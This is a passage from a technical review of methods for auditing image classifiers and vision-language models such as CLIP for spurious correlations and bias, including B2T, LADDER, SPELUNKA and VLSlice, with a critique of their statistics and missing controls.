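All four rank the informative keyword first in each class, but the score that separates informative keywords from the rest differs among them. Kim and colleagues keep keywords that score above 1.0. This threshold works with CLIP, but with BLIP-2 it would also keep "face", which describes every image in CelebA. The auditor can avoid a fixed threshold by comparing each keyword's score with the score of a word that fits the whole class.

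### An audit of zero-shot CLIP

B2T needs only predictions, so it can audit a zero-shot classifier. Kim and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on ImageNet's training images, whose labels were not used to train CLIP. They focused on the classes with the lowest accuracy and on pairs that CLIP often confused.

| Class | Accuracy on the class (%) | Keyword | Score | Accuracy with the keyword (%) |
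|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 30.0 | flower | 1.03 | 20.9 |
| Ant | 30.0 | bee | 0.99 | 12.9 |
| Ant | 30.0 | black | 0.10 | 18.1 |
| Horizontal bar | 70.8 | playground | 5.09 | 9.5 |
| Stethoscope | 69.1 | baby | 1.23 | 24.4 |

CLIP tends to mistake ants on flowers for bees, horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings, and stethoscopes near babies for pacifiers. Kim and colleagues conclude that CLIP associates flowers more with bees than with ants. This explanation is reasonable, and the text-only tests could not have produced it, but it isn't the only one. Accuracy is also low with "tree" (19.1%), so ants outdoors may be smaller in the picture and harder to see. Accuracy is lower with "black" than with "flower", but the score for "black" is near zero, so an auditor who used only the score would have ignored it.

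Some keywords point to problems with the labels or the captions. A caption may contain "bee" because the captioner misidentified an ant, or because the picture shows a bee. Kim and colleagues found ImageNet images labelled "fly" that show bees, and others that show several objects, such as a computer mouse on a desk with a computer. In such cases the model may be right and the label wrong or incomplete. "Swings" has the highest score for horizontal bars, at 7.01, and some of those pictures may well contain swings.

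A similar audit used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes. An ImageNet classifier recognised 60.7% of wardrobes but none of those with the keyword "cave". One of these was photographed in Tanzania, in a room so dark that the captioner mentioned a cave. The keyword was inaccurate, but it led the researchers to a real difference between homes in poor and rich countries, which they could identify only by looking at the pictures.

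### Hypotheses from a language model

A single keyword can't express that one object has to be to the left of another, or that an attribute matters only for one subtype of a disease. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, therefore give whole sentences to a language model and ask it what the audited model might depend on. The method has five steps:

1. It learns a mapping from the audited model's internal features to the joint embedding space.
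2. It subtracts the average mapped embedding of the misclassified images of a class from that of the correctly classified ones.
3. It retrieves the sentences that best match this difference, 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images. They come from captions or radiology reports, which don't have to belong to the images under test.
4. GPT-4o, a language model, reads the sentences and proposes attributes that the audited model may rely on. For each attribute it also writes several test sentences.
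5. The method averages the embeddings of the test sentences, splits the images by their similarity to this average, and compares the model's accuracy on the two parts.

LADDER subtracts in the opposite order from B2T, so it looks first for attributes that help the model and then for errors on images that lack them. For waterbirds, the retrieved sentences mention docks, boats and the ocean. For landbirds, all five sentences that Ghosh and colleagues print mention a bamboo forest. These sentences describe the shortcut, while B2T's keywords describe the images where it fails.

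The last step improves on a ranked list because it gives an accuracy for each hypothesis. An attribute counts as a problem only if the error rate without it is at least 10% above the whole class's error rate. On NIH chest X-rays, a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was right on about 98% of patients with chest tubes and 31% of those without. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so a classifier that relies on them could miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

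A large accuracy gap doesn't always mean a shortcut. On Waterbirds, LADDER reports an accuracy of 97.3% for flying waterbirds and 68.6% for the rest. Captions that mention flying may also mention water, and spread wings may legitimately make a bird easier to recognise. Such gaps are also likely because LADDER chooses sentences that match the direction in which correct and misclassified images differ, and splitting the images along a similar direction will often produce groups with different accuracy. An auditor should at least measure the gap on images that weren't used to choose the hypothesis.

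The language model contributes most where meaning depends on context. In an artificial dataset, one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and the other class had boxes in random places. LADDER used the captions to identify the boxes' position as the problem. On medical images, Ghosh and colleagues also report a 50% improvement over Domino and a related method, measured by how many of the ten top-ranked images belong to the known slice. They credit this to LADDER's use of the audited model's features, the language model's reasoning, and the information in the captions and reports. The comparison changes all of these at once, so it can't show how much the language model contributes.

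Captions still limit the method. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the retrieved sentences with descriptions that a vision-language model wrote for the correctly classified images. The results were similar for photographs, but for chest X-rays they were worse than with real reports. The researchers also gave the language model patient records instead of captions. For a breast cancer classifier, this revealed a 19.5-point difference in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and the others. The test used the ages in the records, so it relied on existing attribute labels.

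### Scoring regions instead of whole images

The embedding of a whole image mixes the object with its surroundings. A small metal token on an X-ray may affect the prediction but barely change the embedding, in which case neither clustering nor averaging the embeddings would reveal it. RaVL, a method by Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), instead divides each image into regions, embeds them, and clusters similar regions across the dataset. It then looks for clusters of regions whose presence contributes to zero-shot classification errors.

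RaVL is for fine-tuned vision-language models, meaning models trained further on a particular dataset. The RaVL paper reports tests on 654 such models with known spurious correlations, in which the method was 191% better than the closest earlier method at finding the responsible feature. This relative improvement is stronger evidence that the earlier methods were weak than that RaVL is often right. The advantage should be largest for compact features, such as an object beside the bird, because the embedding of the whole image already reflects a feature that fills most of the picture, such as a forest.

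Regions also help with interpretation. If the errors on ants come from the regions with flowers, it is less likely that the ants being too small explains them. But the result is a cluster of image patches, so someone still has to look at them or compare them with text queries to name the feature.

### Describing the images instead of the errors

SpLiCE, the method by Bhalla and colleagues, doesn't use errors at all. It rewrites each image embedding as a short weighted list of words from its vocabulary, and an auditor can then compare the lists for different classes. Let $z$ be the embedding of an image after centring and rescaling to length 1, and let the columns of $C$ be the embeddings of the vocabulary after the same treatment. The weights $w$ minimise

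$$\lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j \quad \text{subject to } w_j \ge 0.$$

The first term makes the weighted words reproduce the image embedding. The second penalises the total weight, which sets most weights to exactly zero, so the description uses few words. The weights can't be negative because a description such as "bird minus forest" would be hard to interpret.

The penalty can leave an attribute out of the description even when the image contains it. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with "bird" at (1, 0), "water" at (0, 1) and "waterbird" at (0.8, 0.6), and the image is also at (0.8, 0.6). The method could reproduce the image with 0.8 of "bird" and 0.6 of "water", for a total weight of 1.4, or with "waterbird" alone, for a total of 1. The penalty is smaller for "waterbird" alone, so the best solution gives it a weight of $1 - \lambda$ and gives the other two words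 zero, which omits the image's water component from the description. An auditor can reduce this risk by removing class names from the vocabulary first.

Averaging the weights over the images of a class shows which words are typical of it. Bhalla and colleagues did this for CIFAR-100 and found that "swimwear" was a prominent concept for the class "woman". This is useful to anyone who plans to train on the dataset, because swimwear doesn't define the class and few people would have thought to label it.

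The association between swimwear and women is a correlation in the data, and doesn't show that any model uses swimwear to recognise women. The embeddings come from CLIP and the classes from the dataset, so the weights would be the same whichever classifier the auditor wanted to test. Models trained on identical data can also differ greatly in how much they rely on the same correlation. To test for this reliance, the auditor could compare the average weights of a model's misclassified images with those of its correctly classified ones. If "swimwear" had a much lower average weight among the women the model misclassified, that would suggest a dependence, but this test, like all the others, would need the model's errors.

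### When there are no errors to explain

Every method here that tests a model needs images on which the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. Suppose a held-out set contains 200 waterbirds, with 95% of them on water, as in the Waterbirds training data, and the other ten on land. A model that classifies 60% of those ten correctly makes four errors on them, so B2T has four captions from which to extract "forest". Errors with other causes could easily outnumber these four.

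Jain and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. In their main experiment on age, the held-out set had equal numbers of old men, old women, young men and young women. When they gave the held-out set the same skew as the training data, the SVMs had fewer counterexamples to learn from, but the captions still revealed gender. However, counterexamples made up 20% of each class (810 images against 3,240), so we can learn little from the result about data where they make up 1% or 5%.

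An accurate model causes the same difficulty because it makes few errors. A standard classifier reached 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Jain and colleagues therefore ran most of their experiments on a weaker classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, and later found similar patterns with the larger training set. But a model can also be accurate because it relies on a shortcut, if the held-out images contain the same correlation as the training images.

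If all the waterbirds are on water, the background causes no visible errors. Domino still returns clusters, and B2T still returns keywords, but they describe other causes of error, such as unusual poses. The score for "forest" is close to zero because neither the errors nor the correct predictions show a forest. It would also be close to zero for a model that ignored the background.

An auditor can tell these cases apart by ranking the waterbirds by their similarity to "in a forest" and looking at the top images. If some of them show forests and the model classifies them correctly, the low score is reassuring. If none show forests, the auditor has to find or create images that do, or use a method such as WASP, which uses the classifier's weights and doesn't need these images.

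## Auditing image rankings without any labels

The methods that compare attributes with errors need a correct answer for each image, but image search has none. If someone searches a collection of faces for "good person", no face is a correct or incorrect result, so an auditor has no errors to analyse. The auditor can still check which attributes are more common among the top results than in the rest of the collection.

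### Comparing the top results with the pool

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, make this comparison with a method of the same name. It starts from a pool of images of one kind, such as faces or jewellery, and has five steps:

1. BLIP, a captioning model, describes every image in the pool.
2. Llama 3.1, a language model, extracts objects and descriptors of at most two words from each caption, such as "plaid shirt". Parent and colleagues call these entities.
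3. A clustering program merges entities with the same meaning, such as "television" and "TVs". Entities that appear fewer than ten times drop out. Each image now has a pseudo-label, present or absent, for every remaining entity.
4. The audited model ranks the pool by similarity to a query, and the program takes the top $k$ images.
5. The program compares how often each entity occurs in the top $k$ and in the whole pool. It repeats this on 1,000 random resamples of the images, drawn with replacement (a bootstrap), to see how much the difference varies.

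If $\hat{\ell}_e(x)$ is 1 when the caption of image $x$ mentions entity $e$ and 0 otherwise, the difference for a pool of $n$ images is

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}(e) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in \text{top } k}\hat{\ell}_e(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{pool}}\hat{\ell}_e(x).$$

Parent and colleagues call this shift frequency bias. They report an entity only if its 95% bootstrap interval excludes zero. In most of their results, they also require the difference to be at least five percentage points.

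The five-point minimum can hide rare attributes. If wheelchairs appear in 3% of the pool, their share can fall by at most three points, so the method would not report them even if the top $k$ contained none. An auditor who cares about a rare attribute should also look at the ratio of the two shares.

The method needs no attribute labels, but someone must assemble a suitable pool of images. Parent and colleagues drew pools of up to 2,000 images each from datasets that people had already sorted into categories such as "TV" and "jewelry". In a mixed collection, a search for "jewelry" would return mostly jewelry, and "necklace" would be over-represented because necklaces are jewelry, not because of a spurious feature.

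### What the audits found

On FairFace, a face dataset, a search for "good" with the model AIMv2 returned a higher proportion of smiling faces than the image pool contains. The query "person" is a cleaner test because it fits every face equally well, so no attribute should affect the ranking. Yet twenty entities shifted by more than five points in at least one of the five models tested.

To check whether these associations come from the models rather than from one dataset, Parent and colleagues repeated the search on UTKFace, another collection of faces. The association kept its sign in 14 of the 15 combinations of entity and model they compared. The table shows seven of these combinations, with values in percentage points.

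| Entity | Audited model | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | AIMv2 | +18.7 | +16.8 |
| Asian man | AIMv2 | +16.9 | +11.9 |
| Smiling | AIMv2 | +12.3 | +6.0 |
| Smiling | CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on public data | −8.7 | +2.0 |
| Smiling woman | SigLIP | +7.7 | +15.0 |
| Asian man | CLIP ViT-B/16 | +6.9 | +1.9 |
| Shirt | CLIP ViT-B/16 | +6.1 | +0.4 |

If the signs on UTKFace were random, with either sign equally likely, 14 or more matches out of 15 would occur about once in 2,000 trials. But the combinations are not independent, since they involve only 12 entities and seven of them come from AIMv2. Agreement in sign is also a lenient standard, since "shirt" counts as a match even though its shift nearly disappeared. The large AIMv2 shifts for Asian faces are much more convincing.

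In another experiment, Parent and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by turning a random half of the TV photographs grey, then searched for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 images were grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million trials. Because they chose the grey images at random, other differences between the images are unlikely to explain the result. This is an easy case, however, because the change affects the whole picture and half of the pool.

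The test on Waterbirds is weaker. Parent and colleagues report that the method extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" at high frequency from the test images, and count this as recovering the known correlation. But high frequency only shows that the captions often mention backgrounds. To be evidence of a shortcut, the frequency of these words would have to differ between the top results for a query like "waterbird" and the pool.

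### What an AUROC of 0.93 measures

Parent and colleagues also measured how well the entities predict the ranking. They computed each image's similarity to each of the entities with the largest shifts. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on half of the images to predict from these similarities whether an image is in the top 5% for the query. The AUROC on the other half measures how well the classifier separates the top images from the rest, where 0.5 is chance level.

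For comparison, they adapted earlier methods to the same task, including Domino, RaVL and the failure directions method by Jain and colleagues. That method needs class labels, so it has no average over all six queries.

| Query and number of features | SPELUNKA | Domino | Failure directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewellery, 2 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Jewellery, 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Jewellery, 8 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
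| Jewellery, 16 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Average of six queries, 2 | 0.78 | 0.66 | – |
| Average of six queries, 16 | 0.93 | 0.79 | – |

For the jewellery query, SPELUNKA's 95% interval with two entities runs from 0.48 to 0.65, so it may be no better than chance. An auditor who read only the first two entities would learn little about the ranking.

A high AUROC doesn't establish that the entities are spurious, or even that they appear in the top images. The model ranks an image $x$ by its similarity to the query embedding $t_q$. If some combination of the entity embeddings comes close to the query, so that $t_q \approx \sum_i c_i t_{e_i}$, then

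$$x^\top t_q \approx \sum_i c_i\, x^\top t_{e_i}.$$

The classifier can then approximately reconstruct the ranking from the entity similarities, whatever the images show. Similarities to words close in meaning to the query, such as "bracelet" for "jewelry", should be especially predictive of the ranking. An image's similarity to a word is also an unreliable sign that the image shows what the word names. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports failure rates of 40–50% for CLIP scores used to separate images with a concept from images without it.

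Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the obvious control, which is to repeat the test with 16 entities picked at random from the same list. Research on concept bottleneck models, which classify images using only their scores for a list of named concepts, suggests that this control matters. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot et al., 2026) found that linear versions reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when the "concepts" were random strings or terms from Roman law, and argues that comparisons with irrelevant concepts should be standard. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) found that models using meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than those using random ones.

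Those models typically use far more than 16 concepts, so random entities could still fail here. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) classified 200 bird species using CLIP's similarity scores between images and words. With 512 words, random ones did as well as attributes from GPT-3, but with 64 they did much worse. But reproducing one ranking is easier than telling 200 species apart, so fewer words might be enough. The result is hard to guess without running the control.

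A more direct test would train the classifier on the pseudo-labels instead of the similarities. It would then measure how well the things mentioned in the captions predict the ranking, which is what an auditor wants to know.

### When the captioner is wrong

Captioners make mistakes, but Parent and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the direction of the result. Suppose that the captioner mentions an entity in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't. If the entity's true share in a set of images is $p$, its expected share in the captions is

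$$\alpha p + \beta(1-p) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)p.$$

Subtracting the pool from the top $k$ cancels the first $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{obs}}] = (\alpha - \beta)(p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{pool}}).$$

The measured difference therefore has the correct sign whenever $\alpha > \beta$, meaning the captioner does better than chance on that entity, but it is smaller than the true difference. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 10 points becomes 7.

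The argument lets the error rates differ between entities, but it assumes that each entity has the same rates in the top $k$ as in the pool. If that fails, the sign can flip. In this invented example, the captioner never mentions a smile that isn't there, but it detects real smiles more reliably in the top $k$:

| | True share smiling (%) | Smiles detected (%) | Share in captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
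| Top $k$ | 30 | 90 | 27 |
| Whole pool | 40 | 50 | 20 |

Smiling people are under-represented by 10 points, but the audit would report them as over-represented by 7. A smaller gap in detection rates can make the audit report a bias where none exists. If 40% of both sets were smiling, and the captions detected 90% of smiles in the top $k$ but 75% in the pool, the measured rates would be 36% and 30%, a difference large enough to pass the five-point minimum. More data wouldn't help, because the bootstrap measures random variation and this error is systematic.

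Unequal error rates are plausible because the top results may be clearer or closer pictures, in which a captioner can detect a smile more easily. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a vision-language model labels the images used to train a concept detector. When they flipped 25% of the correct labels at random, the detectors were still 98% accurate. With labels from CLIP, accuracy fell to 56%, because CLIP's errors depended on the content of the images. Their images were simple coloured shapes, which are unfamiliar to such models, so errors on ordinary photographs may be less systematic.

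The same reasoning applies to rankings, because the audited model computes them from the image embedding. Errors that depend on what the embedding encodes can easily differ between top-ranked images and the rest. The UTKFace check doesn't rule this out, since a captioner that detects smiles better in highly ranked faces would probably do so in both datasets.

Parent and colleagues have some evidence that their captions are good enough. For types of jewellery and for happy people, where human labels exist, the frequencies in the captions closely matched the true ones, and three captioners gave broadly similar results. But a ring in a product photograph is easy to recognise, and subtler attributes may be harder. An auditor can check the captions for one reported entity by hand-labelling it in a sample from the top $k$ and another from the pool, which is far less work than labelling every attribute.

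### Many entities, many chances

Even with equal error rates, a difference can arise by chance. Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed difference is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k}+\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\log\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

of its expected value. For the top 100 of 2,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 15 points. At that size, the theorem would guarantee the direction of only the two largest FairFace shifts, those for Asian women and Asian men in AIMv2. The bound is deliberately cautious and smaller differences can be real, but for those the auditor has to rely on the bootstrap.

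The bootstrap interval covers one entity at a time. If an auditor tests 200 entities and none of them affects the ranking, about 10 will still have a 95% interval that excludes zero. Reporting an entity when it is significant in at least one of five models produces more false positives. If the models' errors were independent, an entity with no effect would be reported 23% of the time. The models are similar, so the real figure is probably lower, but it is above 5%. Parent and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons.

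A common correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The auditor computes a p-value for each of $m$ entities, sorts them from smallest to largest, and finds the last position $i$ where

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q.$$

Everything up to that position is reported, and $q$ is the share of false findings that the auditor will accept, such as 10%.

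Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use this procedure to find groups of people for whom a model performs poorly, and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines it with newer tests. Cherian and Candès prove that it works in large samples if the outcome is binary and the comparison value is known, even when groups overlap, as "smiling" and "smiling woman" do. A ranking nearly fits these conditions. The outcome is whether an image is in the top $k$, and the comparison value is $k/n$. An entity is over-represented exactly when its images reach the top $k$ at a rate above $k/n$. The fit isn't perfect because whether one image reaches the top $k$ depends on the others.

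A second safeguard is to search for entities in one half of the images and test them in the other. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) did this for collections of text. One language model proposed differences between two collections, and another checked them and kept those with a p-value below 0.001. The researchers picked 21 that looked likely to hold up and paid people to judge them on the unused half. Only 13 passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate. Some of the other eight may be real differences, since people judged fewer than 200 texts for each.

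In all five examples that the study discusses in detail, the difference was also 1.4 to 3 times as large according to the model as according to people. Equal error rates should make differences smaller. Choosing findings with high scores and noise in the human ratings could each explain some of the excess, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that the error rates are equal.

### Over-represented is not yet spurious

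Even a real difference doesn't show that the model uses the attribute. Suppose half of a pool are women, 60% of the women and 40% of the men are smiling, and a model ranks faces only by whether they smile. If everyone in the top $k$ is smiling, 60% of them should be women, so "woman" would be over-represented by 10 points although the model ignores gender. The auditor can detect this by comparing only smiling faces. Women should be no more common among those in the top $k$ than among all smiling faces in the pool. This works only if the captions mention the attribute the model responds to. The auditor can't hold lighting constant, for example, if no caption describes it.

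Whether the attribute should matter depends on the query. "Gold" in the top results for "expensive" could be reasonable, and "bracelet" in the top results for "jewelry" reflects the meaning of the word, but "Asian woman" in the top results for "person" is hard to justify. Parent and colleagues say their method doesn't assess whether an association is harmful or relevant, and they leave this to human judgement.

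### Letting a person steer the search

Slyman, Kahng and Lee, in *VLSlice*, involve a person throughout the search. Their tool, VLSlice, needs no captioner. The user writes a baseline caption, such as "A photo of a person", and a second caption, such as "A photo of a CEO". The tool keeps the images that best match the baseline, 3,000 in their study, and scores each by how far it rises or falls when the caption changes:

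$$\Delta C(x) = P_{\text{CEO}}(x) - P_{\text{person}}(x),$$

where $P$ is the image's percentile among the images kept. A photograph at the 40th percentile for "person" and the 80th for "CEO" scores 0.40. As in an attribute score, the subtraction reduces the effect of what the two captions have in common, but an image already at the top for "person" has no room to rise.

The tool then groups images that look alike and have similar scores. The user selects a slice, such as people in suits, and can ask for similar groups or for "counterfactual" groups, which look similar but have scores of the opposite sign. A final plot shows whether images closer to the slice tend to score higher.

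Counterfactual groups help users notice that a slice is narrower than its name. One participant in the user study set out to collect images of formal wear, then realised from the counterfactual images that he had collected only men in suits. Users of a plain ranked list often made the same mistake without noticing, and were still fairly confident that their slices were coherent.

Slyman and colleagues randomly assigned each of 22 participants with a background in machine learning to VLSlice or to the ranked list, which used the same scores without the groups. Each participant spent 15 minutes on the pair "person" and "CEO" and 15 on the pair "house" and "nice house". Both tasks used CLIP and crops from a large photo collection.

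| Outcome | Effect of VLSlice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Images collected | +84.6 | 0.017 |
| Slices found | +0.6 | 0.295 |
| Coherence of slices (F1, 0 to 1) | +0.215 | 0.006 |
| Relevant images missed | −2.1 | 0.35 |

The effects on images collected and on coherence would both remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%. VLSlice users found different slices, though not clearly more of them. On the CEO task, 62% of their slices concerned gendered features, skin tone or age, compared with 34% for users of the ranked list, who more often picked out qualities like blur or black and white. One VLSlice user found that CLIP associated darker skin with lower "CEO" scores.

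The study measured how well people assembled slices, but didn't establish how many of the slices reflect a real bias in CLIP. Multiple testing is also harder to correct for here, because someone who browses groups until one looks interesting has made an unknown number of comparisons. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses α-investing, which suits this problem because the number of tests need not be known in advance. The procedure starts with an allowance for false findings, uses up some of it on each test, and adds to it after each discovery. But it requires the user to run a formal test for each idea, rather than just glance at a group of pictures.

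VLSlice also uses the audited model to select the images it examines. If CLIP doesn't match photos of some people to "A photo of a person", those photos are left out of the 3,000 images, and the tool can't show that CLIP treats those people differently. Slyman and colleagues therefore warn against using the tool to argue that a model has no bias. SPELUNKA avoids this problem when its image pool is selected without the audited model, but like B2T it misses whatever the captioner leaves out.

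## Checking that the model depends on the attribute

A high score shows that an attribute tends to occur with a model's errors, its top results or one of its classes, but not that the model uses the attribute, because something else in the same images could be responsible. To test for dependence, an auditor has to change only the attribute and see whether the output changes. The auditor can make this change in the image, in the regions that the model uses, in the image's embedding or in the class prompts, but in practice each of these changes also alters something else.

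### Generating images with the attribute

Păduraru and colleagues tested three attributes that WASP had found in the weights of a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. One was firemen, which WASP had linked to the class "fire truck". To test it, they used FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, to make 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl" and 1,000 from "firemen and a peafowl", and checked by hand that the images matched the prompts. The images for the other two tests showed a dog on the lap of a man reading a newspaper, and a dog near shrimp and pasta.

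| Class in the image | Added attribute | Correct without it (%) | Correct with it (%) | Class linked to the attribute | Predicted as that class with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0 | 5.3 | Fire truck | 93.4 |
| Mexican hairless dog | Reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | Crossword | 36.6 |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp | 99.8 | 10.6 | American lobster | 37.2 |

The model never predicted the linked class for images without the attribute. ImageNet has no class for firemen and the images show no fire trucks, so a prediction of "fire truck" is wrong.

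Both prompts specify a peafowl but not how it should appear. In a picture that also includes several firemen, the bird will probably be smaller, and perhaps partly hidden or off to one side. Accuracy could therefore fall because the bird is harder to see, regardless of what the model has learned about firemen.

The errors are evidence against this explanation. Accuracy fell by 94.7 points and "fire truck" predictions rose by 93.4, so nearly all the lost predictions went to the class WASP had identified in advance. If the bird were just too small, the model should have confused it with other birds or with a variety of objects. The evidence is weaker for the Bernese mountain dog, where "American lobster" accounts for only 37.2 of the 89.2 points lost. ImageNet has classes for plates and carbonara, so some of the other answers may correctly describe the pasta. Shrimp also look like small lobsters,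 so the model may be confusing two similar animals instead of relying on a shortcut.

Păduraru and colleagues also gave the same images to many other ImageNet classifiers. With firemen present, a ResNet-50 classified the peafowl with 30.1% accuracy using older weights and 80.1% using newer ones. Five models stayed above 99%. The bird must therefore be recognisable in almost all the images, so crowding alone can't explain the failures. Crowding could still contribute, since a model may rely more on the firemen when the bird is small.

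Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts affect state-of-the-art models in general. But their tables for the other classifiers report only accuracy, so they don't show whether those models also answered "fire truck". The two sets of images also seem to differ in more than the added attribute. In the same tables, two RegNet models recognised the Bernese mountain dog more often next to shrimp and pasta than without them (67.8% against 54.4%, and 69.4% against 62.1%). Food is unlikely to make a dog easier to recognise, so the dogs' pose or framing probably differed between the sets.

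A better control would add something else of about the same size, such as "gardeners and a peafowl". If the model still recognised the peafowl among gardeners, the effect would be specific to firemen. Editing firemen into an existing picture of a peafowl would be a stricter control, because the bird would keep its size and position. Neither control would show which part of the attribute matters, such as the firemen's helmets, hoses or uniforms.

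### Masking regions of a real photograph

Masking avoids the generator. The auditor keeps a real photograph, with every object at its original size and position, and hides one part of it from the model. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, do this for versions of CLIP that cut an image into patches:

1. A clustering program groups patches with similar embeddings, so that the bird might form one cluster and the water another.
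2. For one cluster $k$ at a time, the method blocks attention to its patches in every layer of the image encoder, so they can't influence the image embedding.
3. It records how far the image's cosine similarity with a class prompt falls, from $s$ to $s_k$.
4. It divides each fall by the sum of all the falls, which gives the cluster's share of the importance:

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}.$$

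Blocking attention to a region has an advantage over painting it black, because the model could respond to the black shape itself. The resulting heatmaps seem to highlight the regions that matter. When Agarwal and colleagues gradually replaced the top-ranked pixels with noise, accuracy averaged 0.18 across the steps, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. A lower average is better because it means accuracy fell sooner.

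They used the heatmaps to re-examine CounterAnimal, a benchmark of 45 animal classes from *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024). For each animal, CounterAnimal has an "easy" set of photographs and a "hard" set with a different background, on which CLIP is less accurate. Wang and colleagues took the drop in accuracy as evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds.

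For the reanalysis, Agarwal and colleagues used a segmentation program to outline the foreground in each photograph. They counted an error as background-driven if the heatmap for the predicted class overlapped mainly with the background. For the remaining errors, they used GPT-4o to assess whether the predicted and correct classes look alike. The last row of the table is the product of the first two.

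| CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Images misclassified (%) | 32.1 | 46.6 |
| Errors that are background-driven (%) | 6.23 | 7.26 |
| Images with a background-driven error (%) | 2.0 | 3.4 |

By this count, the background explains only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two sets. Mistaking one class for a similar one, such as a jaguar for a cheetah, made up 60.4% of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues also blame viewpoint and scale, but for CounterAnimal they support this only with examples, such as flamingos standing in different poses in the two sets.

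The reanalysis probably underestimates the role of the background, because it uses only the score of the predicted class. In an invented example, a photograph of a jaguar scores 0.30 for "cheetah" and 0.29 for "jaguar". Masking the animal lowers both scores by 0.08. Masking the background lowers "cheetah" by 0.02 and leaves "jaguar" unchanged. The heatmap for "cheetah" assigns 80% of the importance to the animal, so the method records a confusion between similar classes. But without the background, "jaguar" would score higher, at 0.29 to 0.28. A test of dependence should measure how masking changes the difference between the two scores.

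The definition of foreground is also broad. Agarwal and colleagues asked the segmentation program for the class and for "foreground objects", so that distractors such as a bucket would count as foreground. An error caused by a co-occurring object, like the firemen beside the peafowl, would therefore not count as background-driven.

Wang and colleagues also support their reading by noting that the same pairs of sets have little effect on models trained on ImageNet. If the hard photographs were difficult only because of poses or similar species, those models should do badly on them too. But some of this contrast comes from the selection, because Wang and colleagues chose pairs where CLIP did badly on one side, and a model not used to choose them would tend to show a smaller drop anyway.

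### Varying one factor at a time

To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds, from a railway track to a living room. This gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 more versions of each image, with changes such as a smaller object, a new viewpoint or a flip, for a total of 396,000 images.

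Changing the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy barely fell for chimpanzees and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. The table shows what happened when another factor changed as well. Its last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that were background-driven.

| Version of the image | Accuracy (%) | Errors that are background-driven (%) | Images with a background-driven error (%) |
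|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| New background, upside down | 35.2 | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| New background, smaller object | 25.0 | 33.9 | 25.4 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the heatmap results. The edit was supposed to change only the background and it lowered performance by 23.8 points, yet the heatmaps attribute errors to the background in only 7.5% of the images. Either the editing model also damaged the objects, or the heatmaps miss many errors that the background causes (as in the jaguar example), or both.

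Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a new viewpoint makes CLIP less accurate without making it rely more on the background, because the share of errors caused by the background barely changes. But the number of errors grows, so the proportion of all images with such an error rises from 7.5% to 12.4%. Shrinking the object more than triples this proportion. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant by a railway track at its original size, but called it a freight car when the elephant was smaller.

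If shrinking an object is enough to make CLIP rely on its surroundings, then part of the firemen's effect in the generated peafowl images may come from the space they take up. Patch size also seems to matter. In two models trained on the same data, the background caused 50.7% of the errors on small objects with patches 32 pixels wide and 30.5% with patches 16 pixels wide.

COVAR also allows a simpler test without heatmaps. Agarwal and colleagues pooled all the images with the same background and looked at CLIP's most frequent answers. Because the objects vary, these answers show which classes the background makes CLIP more likely to predict. On railway tracks, they included "electric locomotive" and "bullet train", even for unrelated objects.

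### Editing the embedding

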